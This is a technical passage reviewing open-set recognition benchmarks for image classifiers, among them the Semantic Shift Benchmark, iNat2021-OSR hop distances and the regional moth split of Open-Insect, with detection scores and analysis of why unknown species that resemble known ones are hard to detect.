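Vaze and colleagues also wanted it to be clear what counts as a new class. Suppose a classifier has learned Labradors and British Shorthair cats and then receives a photograph of a poodle. The poodle is new if the classes are breeds, but not if they are "dog" and "cat", and two training classes are too few to show which is meant. A hundred bird species make it much clearer that the classes are species, so three of the four tests use datasets that each cover one kind of thing.

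### Birds, cars and aircraft

The bird test uses CUB. Annotators marked every CUB photograph for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The share of a species' photographs that show each attribute gives a list of 312 frequencies, m, for that species. The similarity between an unknown species u and a known species k is then

S(u, k) = (mᵤ · mₖ) / (‖mᵤ‖ ‖mₖ‖)

This equals 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if the species have no attributes in common. The grade of an unknown species depends on its highest similarity to any known species.

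This example uses three attributes with invented frequencies: black plumage, a hooked bill and a yellow breast. The known species are the American crow (0.9, 0.1, 0) and a goldfinch (0.2, 0, 0.9), and the unknown species is the fish crow (0.9, 0.2, 0). The fish crow's similarity is 0.99 to the American crow and 0.21 to the goldfinch. Only the higher similarity counts, so the fish crow is a hard unknown however many goldfinches are in the training set.

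Vaze and colleagues ranked the unknown species by this number and divided them into easy, medium and hard. They chose the known species by drawing a million random sets and keeping the one that left the hardest unknowns.

Aircraft labels already form a hierarchy of manufacturer, family and variant, such as Airbus, A330 and A330-300. An unknown variant is hard if a known variant belongs to the same family, so the A330-300 is hard if the A330-200 is known. It is medium if it shares only a manufacturer with a known variant, and easy if no known variant has the same manufacturer.

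For cars, Vaze and colleagues had only the class names, which give the make, model, body type and year. A hard unknown matches a known car in everything but the year. A medium one shares the make and model but not the body type, and an easy one shares only the make. Vaze and colleagues found the medium and hard cars about equally similar to the known ones, so they merged the two grades. They call the car grades the most troublesome to define, because the names don't always reflect how similar two cars look.

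"Easy" therefore means different things in different tests. An unknown car class graded as easy still shares its make with a known car, while an unknown aircraft class graded as easy comes from a manufacturer that is absent from training.

### Summed distance in the ImageNet tree

In the ImageNet test, all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K are known. The unknown classes come from ImageNet-21K-P, a processed version of the full ImageNet collection with about 11,000 classes. Vaze and colleagues counted the steps along the WordNet tree from each candidate class to every known class and added up the 1,000 distances. They sorted the candidates by this total and picked 1,000 hard classes, which are close to the known ones by this measure, and 1,000 easy classes, which are distant.

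The bird test uses the single most similar known class, whereas this one uses a sum over all of them. The two can disagree, as a small invented tree shows:

- thing
  - animal
    - dog: beagle, boxer, collie, poodle (all known)
    - cat: ocelot (unknown)
  - instrument
    - string instrument: violin (known), viola (unknown)

The path from viola to violin has two steps, up to "string instrument" and down again. The path from viola to any of the dogs has six, because it goes through "thing".

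| Unknown class | Steps to each of the four dogs | Steps to violin | Sum | Steps to nearest known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocelot | 4 | 6 | 22 | 4 |
| Viola | 6 | 2 | 26 | 2 |

A classifier is far more likely to mistake a viola for a violin than an ocelot for a beagle. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, found violas and violins virtually indistinguishable unless a picture shows them side by side. Yet the sum makes the viola the more distant class, and so the easier unknown, because most of the known classes are dogs. The real ImageNet-1K is also skewed toward dogs, with more than a hundred breeds.

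With 1,000 known classes, one very similar class has almost no effect on the sum. Moving a known class from 20 steps away to two lowers the sum by only 18. Depth in the tree matters much more. An unknown class one level deeper in a branch with no known classes is one step further from every known class, which adds 1,000 to its sum. A narrower category is not easier to detect just because WordNet has an extra level there. Lang and colleagues give the irregular depth of ImageNet's classes as one reason for not using ImageNet in their own study of similarity.

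The sum reasonably measures how far a class lies from the training set as a whole. Distance to the nearest known class is better if the concern is that the classifier will mistake a new class for a known one, as with the fish crow. Neither measure fully reflects what the pictures show. In WordNet, "aqualung" is far from the known class "scuba diver", but Yang and colleagues found that nearly every aqualung picture shows a diver wearing one.

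The sum also does not exclude broader or narrower versions of known classes. In the invented tree, "dog" would have a sum of 9 and rank as the hardest unknown, although its pictures could show a beagle. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the real benchmark, where "rainbow lorikeet" is unknown and "lorikeet" is known.

### Class counts and scores

The table gives the number of classes in each grade, with the number of test images in brackets.

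| Test | Known | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 100 (2,884) | 32 (915) | 34 (1,004) | 34 (991) |
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 98 (3,948) | 76 (3,170) | merged with hard | 22 (923) |
| Aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft) | 50 (1,668) | 20 (667) | 17 (565) | 13 (433) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 (50,000) | 1,000 (50,000) | none | 1,000 (50,000) |

Vaze and colleagues compared ARPL, a specialised method, with a plain ResNet-50 classifier scored using MLS. For each known class, ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" that represents everything outside the class, and it treats an image far from these points as known. Vaze and colleagues also improved ARPL's training recipe and called the result ARPL+. The AUROC figures below are in per cent, and "hard" includes both medium and hard unknowns.

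| Test | MLS, easy | MLS, hard | ARPL+, easy | ARPL+, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 | 82.3 | 87.0 | 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.0 |

For cars, MLS's score on OSCR, which also requires the classifier to name the known images correctly, fell from 92.2% on easy unknowns to 81.1% on hard ones. ARPL+'s score fell from 92.8% to 82.3%.

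The same bird classifier, with the same accuracy on known species, has an AUROC nine points lower when the unknown species resemble the known ones more closely. The average precision of MLS (a version of AUPR) was 67.1% on easy birds, 58.2% on medium ones and 47.2% on hard ones. The three groups contain similar numbers of images, so this fall reflects the difficulty of the species, not the share of unknowns in the test. On aircraft, average precision fell further, from 69.2% to 39.6%, but partly because there were fewer hard images.

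Similarity also mattered far more than the number of unknown classes. When Vaze and colleagues drew ImageNet unknowns at random, increasing the number of classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Moving from the easy set to the hard one lowered it by five or six points.

Some of the supposedly unknown pictures contain known objects. These pictures are more common in the easy ImageNet set than in the hard one, so they can hide the difference in difficulty between the two. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a strong modern network, on the full sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned, using the best of 21 detectors each time. On the full sets, it missed 30.0% of easy unknowns and 33.1% of hard ones. On the cleaned samples, it missed 7.3% and 24.0%, so the gap grew from about three percentage points to almost 17.

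AUROC on the full sets was slightly higher for the hard unknowns (92.7%) than for the easy ones (92.1%). After cleaning, it was 94.4% for hard and 98.6% for easy. The cleaned samples have only 208 hard and 151 easy images, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the ImageNet grades do reflect difficulty, despite the crude sum. Papers such as *RankOOD* (2025) still use the uncleaned hard set.

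### Does a better classifier detect more unknowns?

The paper by Vaze and colleagues is subtitled "A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" On the small random-split tests, closed-set accuracy and open-set performance had a correlation of 0.95, which suggests that better classifiers of known classes are also better at detecting unknown ones. One might expect the opposite, since a network that fits its training classes very closely could be worse at detecting anything else. The correlation was measured on three methods, the MSP baseline and two versions of ARPL, all using the same small network.

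Vaze and colleagues also improved the training of a plain classifier step by step on TinyImageNet. With 100 passes through the data and basic settings, it reached 64.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 69.6% with MLS. Longer training, more varied versions of the images and label smoothing raised these to 84.2% and 83.0%. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct answer. Most earlier papers had listed an AUROC of 57.7% for the plain classifier, from networks trained for only 30 passes.

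This is better evidence than a correlation across finished models, because the researchers changed the training and saw both accuracy and AUROC rise. It still doesn't prove that higher accuracy caused the better detection. The step that added label smoothing raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6, so some of the changes may have helped detection directly.

Across networks of several designs tested on ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 for hard unknowns and 1.00 for easy ones. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the "unknown" classes. The correlation may be weaker on the easy set partly because that set has a larger share of known objects, which lower the scores of better classifiers.

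Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations for the link. The first is that more accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated classifier should then have low confidence when it can't identify an image. But calibration is defined on images of known classes, so a well-calibrated classifier could still be confident when shown an unknown class, such as a fish crow.

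The second explanation concerns why unknown images produce the weaker activations that MLS relies on. In the paper's experiments, training increased activations much more for known classes than for unknown ones. It also discouraged large activations for images that were ambiguous to the network. Unknown images often are, so their logits stay small. But an unknown class that closely resembles a known one may not be ambiguous, which would explain why good classifiers still do badly on hard unknowns.

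### How specialised methods compare

If accuracy accounts for much of the difference between detectors, specialised methods should lose their advantage when all methods are trained equally well. Vaze and colleagues tested this by using the improved recipe to retrain ARPL+CS, a version of ARPL that also generates confusing examples. Averaged over the six small tests, the AUROCs of ARPL+CS and the plain classifier with MLS then differed by 0.03 points.

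Vaze et al. also call the two approaches comparable on the new benchmark, but the individual results vary more than that suggests. MLS beat ARPL+ by about four to five points on birds and aircraft and lost by about one on ImageNet. The comparison leaves out ARPL+CS, the strongest version of the specialised method, because training it on this benchmark would have taken too much compute.

In the first TinyImageNet run, replacing MSP with MLS raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered OSCR from 51.4% to 50.7%. Someone who also needs the known images classified correctly might therefore prefer MSP.

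### Replications and exceptions

Rozumnyi and colleagues published results in September 2026 that provide another check on the link. They tested eight ImageNet classifiers, again taking the best of 21 detectors for each. The least accurate, ResNet-50, had an AUROC of 81.5% on the easy set and 78.3% on the hard one. The most accurate, EVA02-L, had the highest AUROC on both sets. Across all eight, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC works out at 0.97 for easy unknowns and 0.92 for hard ones. Without ResNet-50, which is far behind the others, the correlation is 0.83 for both.

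Those figures probably overstate the effect of accuracy, because five of the eight networks had been trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, the source of the benchmark's unknowns. Two others, DINOv2 and DINOv3, had not been trained on those labelled images. Both scored lower on the hard set than all five, even though DINOv3 was more accurate than three of them.

The much larger study by Galil and colleagues gives a less favourable picture. The rank correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, depending on the difficulty of the unknowns. Some of that drop is a statistical effect of comparing models with similar accuracy. Vaze and colleagues had also noticed that the trend looked less clear at very high accuracies. Among the most accurate fifth, a better predictor of detection was how well a model's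 confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on *known* classes. Its correlation with detection was 0.54 to 0.77 in that group, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 across all models. This measure is probably more useful than accuracy for choosing between excellent classifiers, and it requires no unknown images.

Wang and colleagues, a team that includes two of the original paper's authors, found a positive relation on small datasets but an inverse one on large ones. This conflicts with the ImageNet results above, though the choice of models and test data may explain the difference, since their study covers OOD detection in general as well as the detection of new classes. Their results do support simple scores. MLS and the closely related Energy score tended to do best across their small-scale tests. On four of these tests, which used random splits, MLS averaged 90.3% and MSP 88.9%.

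Some training methods improve accuracy but harm detection. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that label smoothing raised accuracy on known classes but always made OOD detection worse, and that more smoothing did more damage. The experiments used classifiers trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Vaze and colleagues found that label smoothing helped on TinyImageNet, but that the best amount on the other small datasets was zero. So the effect of smoothing seems to depend on the dataset.

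Detection can also improve while accuracy stays the same or falls. Lang and colleagues improved detection by discouraging a network from learning the broader groups to which its classes belong. This lowered accuracy, and past a certain point the loss hurt detection too. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a specialised training method that beat the strong plain classifier by one to two points of AUROC on both easy and hard unknowns, with no loss of accuracy on birds, cars or aircraft.

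Gains that small should be interpreted with care, because the benchmark has no separate validation set for choosing a method's settings. *SphOR* (2025), which presents a newer method, therefore uses settings from earlier work instead of tuning on the test images. Tuning on those images could raise a method's score by a point or two without making it better at detecting new classes.

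## iNat2021-OSR: birds and insects split by taxonomic distance

The Semantic Shift Benchmark sorts unknown classes into at most three grades, and "hard" means something different in each of its tests. Lang and colleagues wanted a finer scale with the same meaning throughout, so their 2024 benchmark, iNat2021-OSR, grades each unknown species by its distance from the known ones in the biological classification. The benchmark uses iNat2021, a collection of about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species from the nature platform iNaturalist.

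An unknown species' hop distance is the number of levels one must climb in the classification to reach a group that also contains a known species. If the American crow is the only known species, the fish crow is 1 hop away, because both belong to the genus *Corvus*. The blue jay is 2 hops away (same family, different genus), the American goldfinch is 3 (same order, different family), and the barn owl is 4 (a different order of birds). A frog is 5 hops away, a beetle 6, and an oak or a mushroom 7. When there are many known species, the distance is measured to the nearest one.

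### Hops in zero-shot learning

Hop distance comes from research on zero-shot learning, in which a model uses other information, such as text, to name classes absent from its training images. In *DeViSE* (2013), Frome, Corrado and colleagues trained a model on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K and on text from Wikipedia, so that it could match a picture to a word it had never seen illustrated. They tested it on other ImageNet classes, grouped by their distance from the training classes in WordNet. Its first guess was right for 6.0% of images in the "2-hop" set, 1.7% in the "3-hop" set and 0.8% across all the remaining classes. The number of possible answers also grew, from 1,589 to 20,841, so distance was not the only reason for the fall. Relative to chance, the model did better on the larger sets.

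Those early sets were cumulative, so every 2-hop class was also a 3-hop class (*Integrating Propositional and Relational Label Side Information for Hierarchical Zero-Shot Image Classification*, 2019). In *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019) found that the "2-hop" set contained only classes one step from a training class, and that it mixed broad classes with narrower ones. It included both "raptor" and "cathartid", a kind of raptor, so a model that called a cathartid a raptor was marked wrong for a correct answer. One model's reported accuracy was 21.8%, although between 27.8% and 40.4% of its answers were right.

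Making every class a species avoids the problem of broad and narrow classes. Rodríguez, D'Aronco and colleagues (2022), in *Recognition of Unseen Bird Species by Learning from Field Guides*, used birds from iNat2021, placed each unknown species in one hop group, and had a model identify the birds from field-guide illustrations. The right species was among the model's first ten guesses for 44.8% of images at 1 hop and 30.4% at 4 hops. Close relatives in the training set made naming easier, presumably because what a model learns about one crow species helps it match another to its illustration. Lang and colleagues used the same hop groups for open-set recognition, where resemblance to training species should make unknown species harder to detect.

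### How the species are divided

Lang and colleagues made one benchmark for birds and one for insects. In each, they worked down the classification from whole orders to single species, and at every level they followed five steps:

1. List all the categories at that level as candidates for holding out.
2. Remove the candidates that belong to a group they have already held out.
3. Remove the 20% of categories with the most images.
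4. Remove one "sibling" of every remaining candidate, meaning a category with the same parent.
5. Draw categories at random from the rest until they amount to 20% of all categories at that level, and hold out every species in them. If too few candidates remain for that, take half of them.

The remaining species are the known classes. The published counts match this procedure. For birds, it held out 6 of 32 orders, then 29 of 147 families, 129 of 648 genera and 297 of 1,486 species, each a fifth of the total, rounded down.

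A toy tree of nine birds shows the steps at work:

- perching birds (order)
  - crow family
    - *Corvus*: American crow, fish crow, common raven
    - *Cyanocitta*: blue jay
    - *Pica*: black-billed magpie
  - finch family: American goldfinch
  - thrush family: American robin
- waterfowl (order): mallard
- owls (order): barn owl

In this hypothetical example, the categories with the most images are the perching birds among orders, the crow family among families, *Corvus* among genera and the American crow among species. Because the tree is so small, each "20%" counts as one category.

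| Level | Barred for having the most images | Kept as a sibling | Held out | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | perching birds | waterfowl | owls (barn owl) | 4 hops |
| Family | crow family | thrush family | finch family (American goldfinch) | 3 hops |
| Genus | *Corvus* | *Cyanocitta* | *Pica* (black-billed magpie) | 2 hops |
| Species | American crow | common raven | fish crow | 1 hop |

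The classifier trains on the American crow, the raven, the blue jay, the robin and the mallard. The mallard stays in training at the lower levels because it is the only member of its family here, and holding it out would leave no relative from that family in training.

The sibling rule keeps the distances accurate. If the species-level draw took all three members of *Corvus*, the fish crow would be in the 1-hop test even though its nearest known relative, the blue jay, was 2 hops away. In this tree the American crow's image count already prevents that, but many genera have no species among the most photographed fifth. The order of the draws also matters, because if Lang and colleagues had begun with species, a later draw could have removed the whole genus, including the raven.

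### Which species can be held out

Step 3 preserves training data, but it also affects which species can serve as unknowns. At species level the effect is probably small, because iNat2021 has roughly equal numbers of images per species. The effect may even be realistic, since people rarely photograph species that are new to science.

At higher taxonomic levels, the groups with the most images mostly also have the most species, so the procedure can hold out only the smaller groups whole. The six held-out bird orders average 16 species each, compared with 46 for all bird orders in iNat2021. Held-out insect orders average 29 species, compared with 149 for all insect orders. The held-out insect genera average 1.1 species, so nearly all of them have only one species in the dataset. Perching birds, which make up more than half of all bird species, can be unknowns at 1, 2 or 3 hops but almost certainly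 not at 4.

The sibling rule has the opposite effect at 1 hop, where every unknown must come from a genus with at least two species in the dataset. The 297 bird species at 1 hop come from 118 genera. Distance is therefore confounded with group size. If small, isolated groups also tend to look unusual, some of the difference in difficulty between 1 hop and 4 hops comes from the choice of birds rather than from distance.

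The resulting splits are large by the standards of fine-grained benchmarks:

| Number of species | Known | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 6 hops | 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 745 | 297 | 180 | 170 | 94 | 930 | 2,972 | 4,607 |
| Insects | 1,501 | 505 | 333 | 99 | 88 | 226 | 2,636 | 4,587 |

Each species contributes ten test images. The classifiers train on 210,323 photographs of birds and 398,952 of insects. Lang and colleagues did not have to hold anything out for the 5-hop, 6-hop and 7-hop tests, because a bird classifier never trains on mammals, beetles or plants.

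### Scores from one hop to seven

Lang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, without ImageNet pretraining, which iNat2021 is large enough to make unnecessary. The unknown species are therefore absent from all training data, which is true of few other benchmarks.

Each test uses equal numbers of known and unknown images, so random guessing gives an AUPR of 50% at every taxonomic distance, and scores can be compared across distances. Lang and colleagues treat known images as the positive class, so their AUPR measures how well the detector retrieves known images.

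With MLS and a single network, the AUROC at 1 hop was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects. The bird result means that, in almost a third of pairs of one known and one unknown bird, the detector scored the known bird as more novel. Vaze and colleagues had reported 79.3% for their harder birds, but with 100 known species instead of 745, and with a pretrained network. The insect classifier also identified 82.9% of known insects correctly, compared with 67.4% of known birds for the bird classifier. That fits the link between accuracy and detection, but birds and insects differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

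Detection improved with taxonomic distance. Lang and colleagues trained additional bird classifiers on genus, family and order labels instead of species labels, and tested each at the matching distance. The genus classifier had an AUROC of 76.0% on held-out genera (2 hops), the family classifier 77.4% on held-out families (3 hops) and the order classifier 73.2% on held-out orders (4 hops). The classifier trained on species labels did better than each of them at the same distance, so its AUROC must have risen by at least eight points between 1 hop and 2.

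Given this result, someone who only wants to detect new families of birds should still train on species labels if they exist. Lang and colleagues attribute the benefit to higher accuracy on the known classes, since the classifier trained on species was also better at identifying genera, families and orders.

At 7 hops, performance dropped again for both birds and insects, even though the unknowns there are plants and fungi, which should be the easiest to tell from a bird. Lang and colleagues suggest that many of the bird and insect photographs used for training have plants in the background, so pictures of leaves partly resemble the training images. They did not test this, but one could cut the animals out of their backgrounds before training and check whether the drop disappears.

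The best score also changed with distance. Lang and colleagues compared MLS with the nearest-neighbour score and with a third score, KL-disagreement, which needs several classifiers. They trained five networks from different random starts and measured how far each one's probabilities lay from the average:

K(x) = KL(p̄ ‖ p₁) + KL(p̄ ‖ p₂) + … + KL(p̄ ‖ p₅)

Here pₘ is the list of class probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average of the five lists, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical lists and grows the more they differ. A large total suggests an unknown class.

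MLS performed best at 1 to 6 hops, and KL-disagreement performed best at 7. The nearest-neighbour score was the worst of the three at both 1 and 7 hops. Dividing each feature vector by its length improved the nearest-neighbour score's performance at 1 hop but worsened it at 7. Lang and colleagues found that using a single nearest neighbour worked better than using ten or a hundred, except at 7 hops. A researcher who tuned a detector on distant unknowns could easily pick the wrong settings for close ones.

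### Training a network to ignore kinship

Lang and colleagues suspected that part of the difficulty at 1 hop came from features that related species share. A network that has learned what crows have in common will detect those features in a fish crow too. They therefore tried to train a network to distinguish species without learning which ones are related.

The usual training loss for species, L₀, is the sum of −log p over the training images, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct species. Adding classification heads for genus, family and order gives three more losses of the same kind, L₁, L₂ and L₃. The hierarchy-adversarial loss subtracts them:

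L = L₀ − λ(L₁ + L₂ + L₃)

Minimising this trains the network to predict the species correctly and the larger groups incorrectly. But a head could learn to predict genus badly without any change to the features beneath it. Lang and colleagues prevent this by training the heads to predict genus, family and order from the features as accurately as possible, while training the layers that produce the features to make those predictions harder.

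This requires one change to ordinary training, adding a "gradient reversal layer". Training passes correction signals backwards through the network, and this layer flips the sign of the signals from the three group heads before they reach the layers below. The weight λ starts at zero and rises to a maximum, α, which was 0.25 in the main experiments.

Lang and colleagues also trained a "hierarchy-supportive" network for comparison, adding the three losses instead of subtracting them. The table shows the AUROC at 1 hop, in per cent, for groups of five networks.

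| Score | Birds, ordinary | Birds, supportive | Birds, adversarial | Insects, ordinary | Insects, supportive | Insects, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 70.1 | 71.1 | 72.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| KL-disagreement | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.1 | 74.6 | 73.7 | 72.0 |

Adversarial training improved MLS by 2.6 points on birds and 1.5 on insects. It improved the nearest-neighbour score more but made KL-disagreement worse. With single networks, MLS's AUROC rose from 68.0% to 69.9% on birds and from 75.3% to 76.6% on insects, while accuracy on the known species hardly changed.

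The supportive network does the opposite of the adversarial one but also improved MLS at 1 hop, which counts against the explanation. With single insect networks, both had an AUROC of 76.6%. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on extra tasks, whether the signals are adversarial or supportive. The adversarial network has a clearer lead in AUPR on birds, at 69.1% against 65.9% for the supportive network and 64.8% for ordinary training. Measurements in feature space also support the intended mechanism, since adversarial training moved unknown species away from their nearest known relatives and supportive training moved them closer.

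Adversarial training improved detection at 1 hop but consistently made it worse at larger distances. A wildlife survey that expects both a new crow and an escaped parrot would have to choose which to detect better or run two detectors. Raising α also eventually lowers accuracy on known species. Lang and colleagues examined the effect of α on the 1-hop unknowns themselves, which nobody could do in the field, and they suggest choosing a value small enough to leave known-species accuracy unchanged.

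The paper's supplement shows eight of the ordinary network's most confident mistakes on 1-hop birds, and the adversarial network was less confident in all eight. Choosing one network's worst mistakes gives any other network an advantage, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. The supportive network was also less confident in seven of the eight. In the two cases where the ordinary network's confidence rounded to 100%, the adversarial network's was still 97% and 96%.

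### Why near unknowns look familiar

An explanation that Lang and colleagues cite is the familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer. It holds that detectors of this kind respond to the absence of familiar features and not to the presence of new ones. The logit for a class is roughly a weighted sum of the features the network finds in the image. Suppose the American crow's logit is

z = 4 × (black plumage) + 3 × (stout bill) + 3 × (fan-shaped tail)

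where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. An American crow scores 10. A goldfinch has none of the three features, scores 0 on this logit and will probably score low on the others too, so MLS flags it if goldfinches are not among the known classes. A fish crow has all three and scores 10. Whatever makes it a fish crow does not enter the sum, because the network never had a reason to learn it. (Birdwatchers mostly rely on the call, which no photograph records.)

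Several experiments support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images of the other four classes activated about six. If the hypothesis is right, hiding a known object should also make it look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects in photographs of animals, vehicles and household items, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. A richer set of features should help too. When they trained a network on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes alongside ten known ones, then ignored the additional classes when computing MLS, AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%.

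That last result may help explain why training on species labels works better than training on genus labels, even for detecting new genera. A network must learn many detailed features to separate hundreds of similar birds, so an unknown bird is more likely to lack some of them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more general criticism in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that scores such as MSP measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to choose, which is different from the chance that the image belongs to none of the known classes. Either quantity can be high while the other is low. A photograph containing two known objects makes the classifier's prediction uncertain, though nothing in it is new. MSP and similar scores separated such photographs from the unknowns in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely,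 the classifier labels a fish crow with quite high confidence, even though the species is not one of the known classes.

Scores based on distance between features can fail when the network hasn't learned features that separate an unknown class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

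Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error is irreducible by training an "oracle" for several networks. This is a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both known and unknown images, an advantage no real detector has. They regard its remaining errors as irreducible because the features lack the information needed to tell known from unknown images. On ImageNet-OOD, even the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2, had an irreducible error of more than 5%, though a more flexible, nonlinear classifier might remove some of it. Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because they had no way to identify the useful features in advance. Choosing the best features for one set of unknowns improved detection with the Mahalanobis score on that set but could worsen it on others. This fits the finding that the best detector for birds depends on the hop distance.

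Training several networks does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues point out that plausible models should disagree less as the training data for known classes grows, even though there are just as many unknown classes. In the bird benchmark, five networks trained on the same crows can all classify a fish crow as an American crow. Consistent with this, KL-disagreement performed worse than MLS at 1 hop.

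Another remedy is to add an "other" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but failed with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

For birds and insects, an AUROC of 68% or 75% at 1 hop is poor but well above guessing, so the features of a classifier trained on hundreds of species contain some information about species it has never seen. The three-class network in the dog example needed much less fine detail to separate its classes. The bird and insect results are less bleak than Li and colleagues' conclusion that using a classifier of known classes to detect unknown ones is fundamentally misconceived. Tan and colleagues take a more practical approach for insects, using auxiliary images of similar insects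 to draw a boundary around each known species. An unknown species then only has to fall outside the boundary of the known species it resembles.

### Does taxonomic distance track appearance?

These splits assume that closely related species look alike. Lang and colleagues say in a footnote that they use taxonomic distance as a proxy for semantic difference and assume it correlates with difference in appearance.

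On average, related species do tend to look alike; otherwise, detection would not improve so much between 1 hop and 2 hops. *Taxonomy and evolution predicting using deep learning in images* (2022) provides some evidence from outside this benchmark. It describes a network that predicts the genetic distances between mushroom species from photographs. After training on 32 species, the network identified 39.6% of images from five others, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five. Appearance therefore carries some information about kinship, but the correlation leaves room for many exceptions.

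One source of exceptions is that taxonomic ranks are not comparable between groups. Taxonomists decide what counts as a genus, and beetle and duck specialists have no common measure of how different two species must be to belong in separate genera. One hop may correspond to a smaller or larger visual difference among birds than among insects. The gap between 68.0% and 75.3% at 1 hop is therefore not evidence that new insects are easier to detect than new birds.

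Classifications also change. *BioCLIP* (2023), a paper on a model trained across the tree of life, notes that biologists add, remove and revise names as they discover and reclassify species. The snowy owl once had its own genus, *Nyctea*, until genetic evidence led ornithologists to move it to *Bubo*, the genus of the great horned owl. For a classifier trained on great horned owls, the move shortened the snowy owl's distance from 2 hops to 1, although the photographs stayed the same.

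Members of one species can look very different from one another. Lang and colleagues mention that sex and age can widen the gap between taxonomic and visual similarity. A female mallard looks more like the females of several related ducks than like a male mallard. Rodríguez and colleagues used a field-guide collection that illustrates males and females separately for most species, and they suggest that giving each sex its own representation could improve recognition. Insects are a more extreme case, since a caterpillar looks nothing like the moth it becomes. If the training photographs of a known moth show mostly adults, the detector may score its caterpillar as more novel than an unknown moth. Hop distance doesn't reflect this variation because it is a single number for each pair of species.

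Distantly related species can also look alike. Swifts and swallows look similar in flight but belong to different orders, so an unknown swift can be 4 hops from every known bird and still look like a swallow. Many hoverflies look like wasps, which are also in a different order. The viceroy butterfly resembles the monarch and is in the same family but a different genus, so it would count as a 2-hop unknown. Some species in the same genus look identical in photographs, so no image-based detector could separate them, a problem that also arises with tropical moths.

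An average over 297 species at 1 hop therefore combines species that are nearly impossible to detect with others that are fairly easy. Results for individual species would show how wide the range is. Grading the birds by visible attributes, as Vaze and colleagues did with CUB, would measure similarity in appearance more directly, but someone would have to annotate the attributes for thousands of species, whereas the taxonomy already exists.

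### Limits and later use

Lang and colleagues studied only birds and insects, and do not know whether their findings carry over to food, art or medicine. They think ImageNet is unlikely to help answer this, because its hierarchy is a poor guide to how fine-grained a class is. They also note that their adversarial method requires a hierarchy of labels, so it can't use visual attributes. *SmoothOperator* repeats this objection in October 2026 and describes fine-grained open-set recognition as still comparatively understudied.

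These figures also don't show how much pretraining would help. Most people building a species classifier would start from a pretrained network, which might be better at detecting unknown birds. A fair test with ImageNet pretraining would first have to remove 269 ImageNet categories of wild animals that may overlap with iNat2021.

Researchers have adopted hop distance more readily than the exact splits. Chen and colleagues report hop counts for the moths they hold out by region. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) uses the same iNat2021 birds but divides them at random, so its unknowns include both near and distant species.

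*TerraIncognita* raises a more basic objection, that hop-based splits simulate novelty within well-studied groups such as birds and moths. People have photographed every species in iNat2021 many times and identified it with some confidence. The known bird species in the benchmark have an average of 282 training images each. Even among birds, the best-documented group, iNat2021 covers only 1,486 of more than 10,000 described species.

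## Open-Insect: moths held out by region

Chen and colleagues built Open-Insect mainly from moths, which, unlike birds, still include many undescribed species. Moths also suit long-term monitoring because ultraviolet lamps attract them to automatic cameras and people can identify a lot of them by sight.

Chen and colleagues chose the benchmark's unknown moths by where they live. A moth camera in Vermont is far more likely to record an unlisted species from a few hundred kilometres away than one from Australia. The researchers also expected nearby species to be harder to detect as unknown, an idea they took from Tobler's first law of geography, which holds that near things are more related than distant ones.

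### An earlier split by country

Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues had already tried a split by country in *COOD* (2024). Their classifier learned 972 kinds of vertebrate that occur in Norway and identified 86.3% of test images correctly. They tested it on three sets of unknowns, setting the threshold to flag 1% of the correctly identified known images as unknown. The table shows the percentage of unknown images detected.

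| Unknown images | MSP | COOD |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates from outside Norway | 28.7 | 65.7 |
| Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates | 57.7 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet pictures of things other than organisms | 55.3 | 94.6 |

The foreign vertebrates were the hardest to detect, even though the Norwegian beetles and plants live much closer to the known animals. A regional split is therefore a hard test only if the nearby unknown species are also close relatives of the known ones.

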